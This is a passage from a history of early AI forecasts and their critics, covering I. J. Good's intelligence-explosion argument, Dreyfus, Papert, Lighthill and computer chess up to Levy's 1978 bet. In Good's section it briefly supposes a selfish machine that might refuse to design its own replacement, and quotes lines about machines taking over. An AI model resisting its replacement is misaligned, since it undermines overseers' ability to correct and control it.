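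He went on to say that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. His fullest version of this argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
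2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1959 he had written that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

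The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs an assumption about how hard each improvement is, which Good's definition doesn't include. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor. If each new machine takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into four years. But if each new design is so much harder that it takes twice as long, ten generations will take more than 2,000 years.

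Good answered two other objections. The first was that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He thought it could instead improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He offered little support for this, and nobody knew how intelligence would increase with spending.

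Good (1962) gave his second estimate in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued that the main problem was to match "the latent intelligence of a small lizard", an animal that cannot play draughts (checkers) at all. His reason was that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than one with a lizard's, but that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

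If this is right, Samuel's checkers program left out the hard part, and its progress was a poor indicator of how near general intelligence was. But the time evolution took is weak evidence of how much work engineers face, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and Good had called it wasteful three years earlier.

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser gives Good's cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. Good assumed a cortex of ten billion neurons, so the middle figure works out to five cents per neuron. By 1965 he had raised his estimate to $10 per artificial neuron and $100 billion for a whole brain.

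Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there was one, he expected machines to be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

Good gave a looser date in his 1965 paper, calling an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He now expected that the achievements of people and computers working closely together "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further work, which suggests he had given up on 1978. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network (a set of connected units modelled loosely on nerve cells) and would learn partly through reward and punishment.

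Good thought chess programs were worthwhile because they shed light on artificial intelligence without being too difficult to write. But he thought a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes memorised openings useless.

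Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good's forecast was "c. 1994 ± 10". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), Good also suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

| Year of estimate | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century |
| 1962 | A machine that starts an explosion in science | 1978 |
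| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 |

In 1959 Good's central date was 1979, 20 years away, and in 1970 it was 1994, 24 years away. Part of the change may come from the wording, since a useful brain sounds easier to build than an ultraintelligent one. The two goals probably differ little, however, because in 1959 he doubted that any artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to the size at which the explosion would begin.

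### Shannon and Licklider on what was missing

Shannon and Good agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. He also thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which many parts work together and no single part has a simple function. He was almost certain that small enough components would be available within a decade.

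Good and Shannon differed over whether anyone could design a human-level machine. Good thought it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. He argued in 1959 that a large enough network with random connections would contain every network anyone could need, so training could strengthen the useful parts. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. The simulated networks of the time had a few thousand elements at most.

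Good did not explain in his proposal how training would find the right network. If a designer can include or omit each of just 300 connections, there are 2^300, or about 10^90, possible networks, far too many to try one by one. An effective training method could avoid trying them all, as heuristics do in chess, but in 1959 nobody had shown that one would work on anything like the scale of a brain. Good reported that Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who developed an early neural network called the perceptron, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it.

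In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from imitating neurons without a breakthrough in brain science. He thought that if machines ever became smarter than people and started to take over, it would be "a long way in the future". Shannon never gave a date for human-level machines, but Muehlhauser infers that he did not consider them plausible within a few decades. Shannon also warned that prophecies are often too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line and cannot foresee sudden changes.

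In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. He thought that people and computers would achieve more as partners until then. He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. The 1980 estimate would leave about five years to develop this partnership and fifteen to use it.

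The 1980 date therefore came from the study group, and it concerned military problems, so it is not a forecast of general intelligence. Licklider himself put little weight on it. He wrote that the fifteen years of partnership "may be 10 or 500", but that they should be the most creative and exciting in human intellectual history. His case for partnership did not depend on how long those years lasted.

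### Pierce's question and Minsky's answers

The 1961 panel also argued about whether such forecasts meant anything. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, admitted that he was no expert on computers, then lectured on the limitations of existing programs. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, objected that Pierce's picture was "static" because it was based on the computers of the day and on practices already going out of date, but Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

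Marvin Minsky of MIT then defended the optimists. He said the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, although he doubted it. He was willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human, and that it might eventually read handwriting faster too. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

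This complaint was fair, since a forecast with no deadline can never be proved wrong. McCarthy also had a point, because the weaknesses of current programs do not show how long it will take to overcome them. Pierce did not claim to know how long, and said he found the future hard to talk about. He therefore deserves credit for resisting the optimists' confidence, but not for a correct forecast.

McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon had shared an optimistic view in 1955, when they and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal said that ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including using language and forming abstractions. *AI prediction case study 1* gives a plausible reason for this confidence: computers were already doing mathematics that only highly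 skilled people could do, and there was no obvious reason to think that understanding ordinary English would be much harder.

Minsky published two forecasts in the 1960s. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This is a weak claim, because it says only "may" and a lifetime could easily mean fifty years. In 1967 he made a stronger one, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would still be beyond machines. He also expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" by then. If a generation is 20 to 35 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 2002. "Few" and "substantially" make the forecast imprecise, but it would clearly be wrong if machines still could not do most kinds of intellectual work by the deadline.

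### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The most famous forecast attributed to Minsky is far more extreme, and he denied making it. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* on 20 November 1970, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later. This would have put the machine's arrival in 1978 at the latest.

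Muehlhauser cites two histories of the field, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, which say that Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said it was "made up".

The article is unreliable on other matters. It misspells the name of its main subject, Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It says that with suitable equipment the robot could spend months exploring the moon without instructions from earth, although according to Crevier it could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, although Samuel had reported in 1967 that his program still could not outplay masters. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists responsible for Shakey, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had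 never seen, and that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Some evidence points the other way. Darrach wrote that he checked the prediction with other researchers, many of whom thought it "somewhat wishful" and said "give us 15 years". There were other such forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The idea of a machine that rapidly improves itself had been in print since Good's 1959 report.

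Minsky's denial is also hard to examine because Muehlhauser, writing in 2016, did not know whether a copy of the rebuttal still existed. It is therefore unclear whether Minsky rejected the whole forecast or only the wording and dates. Minsky said in 1997 that he had really shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981.

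Minsky's 1967 forecast shows that he was an optimist, which supports the quotation. But "within a generation" is much longer than three to eight years, so he would have had to shorten his estimate sharply in the three years before he spoke to Darrach. Overall, the evidence against the quotation is stronger. The 1967 statement is a better example of Minsky's optimism because he published it himself. The same caution applies to another famous line in the article, in which Minsky says that if people are lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

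### McCarthy's five to 500 years

A 1977 article quoted McCarthy as saying further progress would need "conceptual breakthroughs". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take five to 500 years. A 1978 article reported the same range for domestic robots. These are the earliest versions of this forecast that Muehlhauser found.

Taken as a forecast, the 1977 statement puts human-level machines between 1982 and 2477, so it can't be proved too optimistic until that range has passed. The longest time in the range is 100 times the shortest, compared with 2.25 times in Good's 1959 range. But there is a serious claim behind the joke about Einsteins: money and engineering would not be enough until somebody had the right ideas. Nobody can schedule a discovery, so a very wide range is a reasonable way to express this.

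McCarthy was probably less cautious earlier. At a conference in 2006 he recalled that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses from this remark and Moravec's account that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to those of Simon and Minsky.

### What groups of experts expected

The RAND Corporation, where Newell had worked, tried to improve on individual guesses with the Delphi method, which it had invented. An organiser sends a questionnaire to a group of experts, summarises the answers without names, and sends back the summary so the experts can revise their estimates. Because they don't meet, a famous or forceful member has less chance to sway the others. But the method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and people may move towards the group's answer simply because others gave it. According to Muehlhauser,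 RAND's 1964 long-range forecasting study, by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, was perhaps the most celebrated early use of the method.

A simpler survey in 1972 gives a better idea of what people close to the field believed about human-level machines. Donald Michie, who had been a codebreaker during the war and now led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows:

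| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less (by 1992) | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years (1992 to 2022) | 32% |
| More than 50 years (after 2022) | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the median answer as 50 years, but adds that the survey apparently offered no option between 20 and 50. Someone who expected to wait 30 years would have had to choose one or the other, so the true median could be well below 50. If expectations in the middle group were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident the respondents were.

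Muehlhauser gives the number of respondents as 67 and AI Impacts gives it as 63, and neither explains the difference. Perhaps 67 people took part and some skipped this question. The percentages do not show which total is right, because no whole numbers of people out of 67 or 63 would round to 27, 32 and 42 per cent. Answers from 60 people, split 16, 19 and 25, would fit. Alternatively, someone may have read the percentages off a chart or rounded them more than once.

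Nearly three-quarters of those who answered expected to wait more than 20 years, and the uncertainty about a few respondents does not affect this main result. This majority was more cautious than Simon was in 1960 or Good was in 1962. But the survey does not show that most researchers had always been cautious. Nobody had asked them the same question in 1960, and by 1972 they had seen Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion pass.

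## Why critics said that success at games would not generalise, 1960 to 1973

Researchers in machine translation, one branch of the field, had a similar disappointment before Simon's ten-year deadline passed. They made quick progress in the early 1950s and then got stuck. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, explained in a 1960 survey why the early progress had misled them.

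### Bar-Hillel and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus of MIT soon turned the same reasoning on chess programs. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, quotes Bar-Hillel's argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers quickly solved a large number of translation problems.
2. Many of them therefore felt that a working system was just around the corner.
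3. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.
4. Their early progress was therefore no sign that good translation was near.

Suppose a team solves 90 of 100 problems in its first year. At that rate, it would finish the other ten in about six weeks. But if each of those ten takes two years, and the team works on one at a time, it would need another twenty years.

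A count of solved problems is a bad guide to how much work remains. Showing that much work remains takes separate evidence that the unsolved problems are hard. Bar-Hillel's evidence was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translation program with only a dictionary and a grammar can't determine which meaning is correct.

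Bar-Hillel also claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and he dismissed giving the machine an encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical". This claim is much weaker, because what people can imagine depends on the methods they know. He qualified it himself, writing that he did not expect consistently good translations from machines that could not learn in a sophisticated sense.

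He was sometimes optimistic too. In 1959 he quoted a colleague's forecast that a machine would read whole printed pages within about two years, then gave a more cautious estimate of five that he had heard. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that the longer estimate had also failed. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, disagreed. He wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale and that the hard part was making them cheaper than human transcribers.

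Dreyfus gave Bar-Hillel's argument its best-known image. Two researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus wrote that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he called this kind of mistake the "first step fallacy". In a 2012 article he credited the name to Bar-Hillel, though it does not appear in the 1960 passage that he had quoted in 1965.

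The tree-climbing comparison fits only if the research could never have reached its goal by the same methods. Papert preferred to compare Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT with the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds but used ideas that later aircraft needed. Someone looking at a new program usually can't tell which comparison fits. In 1958, for instance, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote of a program that played on a reduced board, "we can beat a beginner". That was true, but it didn't show whether the same methods would ever beat a master.

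### Neisser on motives and growth

The psychologist Ulric Neisser raised a different doubt in "The Imitation of Man by Machine", an article in *Science* in 1963:

1. A person's thinking is part of a process of growth that lasts for years.
2. It is bound up with emotions, and it nearly always serves several motives at once.
3. A program has no such history or feelings, and it pursues one goal.
4. A program that plays chess is therefore not doing what a person does when playing chess.

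A father playing chess with his seven-year-old daughter might want a decent game, but also want her to learn something and not give up, all while listening for the oven timer. So he leaves a knight where she can take it. A chess program would score this move as a blunder. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had several goals, such as king safety and control of the centre, but they were all means of winning.

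In 1967 Simon accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that most programs that simulated thinking seemed to have a single top-level goal, almost no role for emotion and only a small role for development. He then proposed two mechanisms to partly address these shortcomings. One ends work on a goal so that no single goal can take up all of the machine's time. The other interrupts work when something urgent happens, and Simon thought it had the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion.

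These mechanisms would explain how the father comes to leave the game for the oven. But taking goals in turn doesn't explain how he chooses a single move that both keeps the game close and teaches his daughter to look for undefended pieces. A programmer could add her enjoyment to Shannon's formula as another weighted feature, but would first need a way to measure it. Simon left the subject of growth for another paper.

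Neisser's argument is more about whether machines resemble people than about what machines can do. A machine might do a clerk's job without having had a childhood. To show otherwise, a critic would have to name something the job requires that only growing up can supply. The argument does explain why people so readily overrate a chess program. A person who is good at chess also has all the other abilities of someone who has grown up, but a program need not have them.

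### Noticing before calculating

Muehlhauser's study of early forecasts calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the period, and Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time. The part about chess starts from a player whom Simon quoted thinking aloud. "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook," the player said, and only then began to work through particular moves. Dreyfus argued as follows:

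1. A player considers fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves reported.
2. The player starts "counting out" moves only after "zeroing in" on a promising part of the board.
3. Zeroing in can't be fast, unconscious counting out. If that process worked well, the player would continue it until the best move came to mind. If it worked badly, there would be no point in repeating it slowly and consciously.
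4. Players must therefore use information in another way. Cues from the whole board stay on the fringes of awareness and make some areas look promising or dangerous.
5. A digital computer can only count out, so it will fail where there are too many possibilities to count.

Dreyfus took the idea of fringe awareness partly from Polanyi, who had told Turing in 1949 that nobody can completely specify a mind.

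Suppose White has a king on g1 and a queen on a5, Black has a king on e8 and a rook on h8, and it is White's move. An experienced player sees at once that nothing defends the rook, and looks for a way to attack it and the king together. Moving the queen to e5 does this. Black must answer the check, and White then takes the rook.

Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by examining each piece and its possible defenders. But a program can do this easily. Even with all 16 black pieces on the board, each has at most 15 possible defenders, so the program needs at most 240 checks, none of which requires looking ahead. Papert pointed out that a chess program has to examine every piece anyway, if only to list the legal moves.

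One of Dreyfus's examples was a chess player who says "he looks weak over here". Nobody knew how to write a rule for making that judgement. Newell had suggested that a program should occasionally look at random for combinations that sacrifice the queen. Dreyfus replied that it should look when the position makes a sacrifice relevant, and that no one had found a heuristic for recognising such positions without also discarding good moves.

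The third premise has a gap, because an unconscious process might be good at narrowing the choice but poor at checking the details, in which case switching to slow calculation would make sense. The last step has a bigger problem, because a machine may not need to zero in even if people do. Papert wrote that our impression of how our own minds work does not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result. In an example from Dreyfus's own paper, the Logic Theorist, which used humanlike rules of thumb, proved 38 of 52 theorems in logic, while a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb.

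Dreyfus also had to explain why Samuel's program did well at checkers. He said that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves", so counting out is enough. This was badly wrong. On Papert's figure of seven legal moves per turn, twenty moves give 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, possible lines, and a computer that examined a million lines a second would need about 2,500 years to search them. Samuel's program went that deep only when captures were pending, and otherwise relied on its evaluation function, as chess programs did. Dreyfus therefore had no good reason to treat checkers and chess as different in kind rather than in degree.

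### What Dreyfus said about computer chess, and the Mac Hack game

The sentence that caused the most trouble for Dreyfus begins, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". It goes on to say that the world championship was only two years away, a dig at Simon's prediction. Dreyfus was reviewing the programs that existed in 1965. He reported that in October 1960 the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. (Papert objected that its authors had not finished debugging it.)

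Others later treated the sentence as a prediction that no computer would ever play amateur chess. Dreyfus complained about this in a note to his 1972 book, and he was right that the sentence is a report, not a forecast.

But Dreyfus did predict limits elsewhere in the 1965 paper. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and said that only two could be programmed. "Significant developments" in the other two, one of which included chess, would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Dreyfus did not say what would count as significant, so it is hard to know what strength of play would have proved him wrong.

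In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. The computing newsletter *SIGART* printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess.

Mac Hack's game against Dreyfus showed that his 1965 report was out of date. It was poor evidence about anything else, because it was a single game against a self-described "rank amateur". Papert used it to pose a dilemma. If Mac Hack was not a significant development, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluded. If it was significant, his method of finding the limits of computers had failed its first test.

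The dilemma is fair for chess. Dreyfus replied in 1972 that Mac Hack had won a few tournament games and then "reached a point of saturation", losing every tournament game it played for two years. He rated computers as class C amateurs at best, and wrote that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. Two bad years for one program are weak evidence of a permanent limit, and Dreyfus criticised others for drawing this kind of inference from early results. His opponents could be careless too. He quotes Michie as writing in 1968 that "today machines can play chess at championship level", which was false.

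### Why a conversation is not like a game

Dreyfus also argued that success at games would not carry over to ordinary life, and this argument does not depend on how well computers play chess:

1. In a game, the relevant facts form a fixed list. In chess these are the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has moved.
2. In everyday life almost any fact can matter, and which ones do depends on what people are trying to achieve.
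3. A machine that examines every fact will never finish. One that works from a shorter list will sometimes leave out the fact that matters.
4. People can respond to the relevant facts without going through all the others.
5. Methods that work for games will therefore fail in everyday situations.

His example was betting on a horse race. Form is a good guide, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner.

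Conversation is full of such cases. Suppose a woman phones a colleague to ask whether he will be in the office tomorrow, and he answers that it has started to snow. She concludes that he probably won't be, because she knows he lives in the hills and that snow closes the road. If they ran a ski shop, the same answer might mean he would be in early. The best move in chess doesn't depend on outside facts like these.

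Papert had three replies. The first was that people miss decisive facts too. Most bettors don't know about the goldenrod, so a machine that sometimes misses such a fact is no worse than they are. Papert accused Dreyfus of proving that machines cannot be infallible and then concluding that they cannot match ordinary people. This is a good answer to the third premise as Dreyfus stated it, though a critic can still say that people miss relevant facts far less often than a machine with a fixed list would.

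Papert also objected that Dreyfus imagined computers searching every list one item at a time. Finding one name among a million that way takes 500,000 looks on average. If the names are in alphabetical order, the computer can repeatedly halve the list and find the name in about 20 looks. But alphabetical order only helps someone who knows which name to look up. The woman on the phone has to think of the road through the hills without anyone telling her that roads are relevant. Papert had shown that a large store of facts need not be slow to search, but not how a program would determine what to search for.

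The third reply concerned ambiguity. Dreyfus had argued that a word's meaning depends on its context, and that the context in turn depends on the meanings of the words, so a computer would go round in a circle. Papert compared this to a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Nobody can find x or y first, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1. A program might likewise work out the meanings of several words together. This answers the logical objection but does not supply a method, and Papert admitted that ambiguity was "a serious problem" in practice. He cited a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems written in English. It worked because each story could be expected to describe an algebraic relationship, whereas a phone call about tomorrow might not.

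Papert, Dreyfus's fiercest critic, agreed with him on the sufficiency claim. Papert thought even the best single-skill program resembled an "idiot savant" more than an intelligent person. He thought intelligence came from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of using it, so an intelligent machine would have to be a large system built by many people. Good had made a related point with his lizard. Papert and Dreyfus disagreed instead about whether anyone could put everyday knowledge into a digital computer, and in 1968 neither could prove his case.

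### Lighthill on search and borrowed knowledge

The criticism with the most immediate consequences came from the mathematician James Lighthill, whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to assess the field. His 1973 report covered robots and language as well as games. The part that bears on games comes to this:

1. Programs solve problems by searching through possibilities.
2. The number of possibilities multiplies with every step or fact that a problem adds. This is the combinatorial explosion, and it makes methods that work on small problems useless on large ones.
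3. Chess programs get as far as they do because people have built their own knowledge of chess into the evaluation function.
4. The programs' success therefore owes a lot to human skill at chess, and says little about what machines could do elsewhere.

The second premise holds for complete searches, where even a computer a million times as fast would look only about four single moves deeper at chess. But pruning and good heuristics reduce the number of lines a program has to search, and looking four moves deeper might improve its play a lot, so the combinatorial explosion doesn't show where progress will stop.

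There was good evidence for the third premise, some of it in Dreyfus's paper. He quoted a survey of pattern recognition in which Neisser and the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge said that a machine could get an adequate set of features only "from a human programmer". He found the same dependence on programmers in work on the General Problem Solver. To help the program plan, the programmers had sorted twelve rules of logic into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the insight, and that the programmers had done it before the program started.

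Samuel's checkers program is a partial exception. It learned the weights in its evaluation function, but Samuel supplied the features. A program that could find its own features would undermine Lighthill's conclusion, because the same method might work on a game that nobody knew how to play well. Dreyfus mentions a pattern-recognition program that did generate its own features, though it only had to tell five letters apart.

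McCarthy and Michie, who had both bet the chess player David Levy that a computer would beat him by 1978, argued against Lighthill in print and on BBC television. McCarthy replied that Lighthill's division of the field left out artificial intelligence as a basic science, the study of how anything can solve problems. Shannon's paper on chess had already started from the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill raised, but 25 years later the field still had no way around it. Michie could point to Freddy, his group's robot at Edinburgh, which picked the parts of a toy out of a heap and assembled them. Freddy was better evidence of usefulness outside games than any chess result, although people first had to teach it about the particular parts.

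According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on Lighthill's report when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

### Which claims the arguments damage

Bar-Hillel's argument weakens the indicator claim. A program that has gone from beginner to master may have completed only the easy part of the journey, and its chess rating can't show how much is left. This is true whatever methods programmers use, but his claim about the toy box depended on the methods of 1960, when people had to enter by hand nearly every fact a program used.

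Neisser's argument and Dreyfus's argument about everyday situations both count against the sufficiency claim. They describe abilities that a champion chess program could lack entirely, and better programming wouldn't add those abilities if the program still only played chess. Dreyfus's argument also counts against the transfer claim, but only for methods that need somebody to list the relevant facts in advance.

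Lighthill also argued against the transfer claim. His argument depends heavily on the methods of the time, because he assumed that people must supply the knowledge. Dreyfus's argument about noticing does too, because he assumed that a computer's only alternative to counting out was a rule that somebody had written down. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) suggest that AlphaZero, a much later program that learned chess by playing against itself, does something like what Dreyfus described. It learned to tell essential features of a position from inessential ones, although it still examines far more positions than a human expert.

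If Dreyfus was right about how people play, however, a machine that became champion mainly by counting out would have won without the ability he thought people use both at the chessboard and in conversation. Its victory would be a reason to reject the sufficiency claim, though Dreyfus did not stress this consequence.

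## How computers came to beat the chess champion, 1968 to 1997

McCarthy and Michie made their bet with David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy had just lost a friendly game to Levy and told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he thought this was "utter nonsense" because he had easily beaten a program at a conference a few weeks earlier. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, offered to bet £500, and Michie asked to take half of McCarthy's side.

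### Levy's bet and the 1978 match

Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. Nobody wrote the terms down. Papert joined later for £250, after offering to bet on five years instead of ten, and the programmer Ed Kozdrowicki added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. The bet was only about beating Levy, a strong player but well below the world champion. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* wrongly traces the bet to a forecast that a computer would beat the champion by 1978, which would have been much bolder.

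The deciding match took place in Toronto. The Chessprogramming wiki dates its first game to 26 August 1978, a few days before the deadline. Levy's opponent was Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, the program ran on a CDC Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers of the day.

Levy knew that the program examined everything for a certain number of moves ahead and nothing after that. He checked each position for short tricks, and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later. He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost, but he drew it and won the next two. In the fourth game he tried a sharp, risky opening to see what would happen, and the program "just killed" him. He went back to quiet moves in the fifth game, won it, and won the match 3½ to 1½.

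Levy thought the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. Levy scored 70 per cent, which fits a gap of about 150 points, but five games are too few to distinguish a 150-point gap from a 200-point one.

McCarthy paid and sent a friendly letter. He wrote that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute-force search. Kozdrowicki never paid. Levy won another bet about five years later by beating the program Cray Blitz. In 1989 he played Deep Thought, which students at Carnegie Mellon University had built, and lost all four games, as he had predicted. McCarthy's forecast was about eleven years too early.

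### Why examining every move won

Shannon had favoured selective search, and most early programmers agreed with him. According to McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, programmers stopped discarding moves in advance in about 1969 and relied on computing power to examine them all. Their programs played better because the older ones had sometimes discarded good moves.

Even a good selection rule often discards an essential move somewhere in a long search. Suppose a rule does so in only one position out of 20. It would then keep the whole of a line of eight single moves only 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent, of the time. A brute-force program cannot overlook a move before the position where it stops searching, though it can still misjudge that position.

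Alpha-beta pruning made brute force affordable. With 35 choices at each turn, eight single moves give 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, lines. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs to score only about 3 million of them:

35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249

This sum has two halves because the program has to prove two things. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it must consider every Black reply but only one good White move each time. Only Black's four moves then vary, which gives 35^4 lines. To show that White cannot get more, the program must consider every White move but only one good Black reply each time, which gives another 35^4. The line in which both sides play their best moves belongs to both groups, so the sum subtracts one. At Shannon's speed of one position per microsecond, the full search would take 26 days and the pruned search would take three seconds.

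No program orders its moves perfectly, since a program that could already identify the best moves would not need to search. Alpha-beta saves nothing with the worst ordering, but a program can get much of the benefit by first trying captures or the move that scored best in a shallower search. Alpha-beta also avoids the main danger of selective search, because the lines it skips cannot affect the decision.

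With good move ordering, searching a single move deeper takes about six times as much work instead of 35 times. The computer scientist Monty Newborn suggested that doubling a brute-force program's speed adds about 100 rating points, so searching a single move deeper should add about 250. The builders of Belle, a chess machine at Bell Labs, tested this rule and found that it held for searches four to six single moves deep. Beyond that, extra depth raised the rating by less than predicted.

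The long-term record gives a similar figure. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rates the best chess programs at 800 in 1956 and over 2,700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of lines of play they could explore grew about ten million times, or 23 doublings, so ratings rose roughly 80 points per doubling. Some of that improvement came from better scoring and stored openings, so speed alone contributed somewhat less than 80 points.

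### Forecasts from ideas and forecasts from speed

Levy was right about his bet. In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he said he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right by about a year. He also guessed, wrongly, that no program would become an International Master before 2000 and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. His reason was "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades".

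Levy had a point about the lack of new ideas. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, said that most strong programs still relied mainly on old ideas, some from the 1950s. But Levy assumed that a champion program would need new ideas, when faster machines turned out to be enough.

Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. He speculated that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. Any program that could would be one of "general intelligence", and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This is the plainest statement of the sufficiency claim. Hofstadter gave no date and said he might revise his answer.

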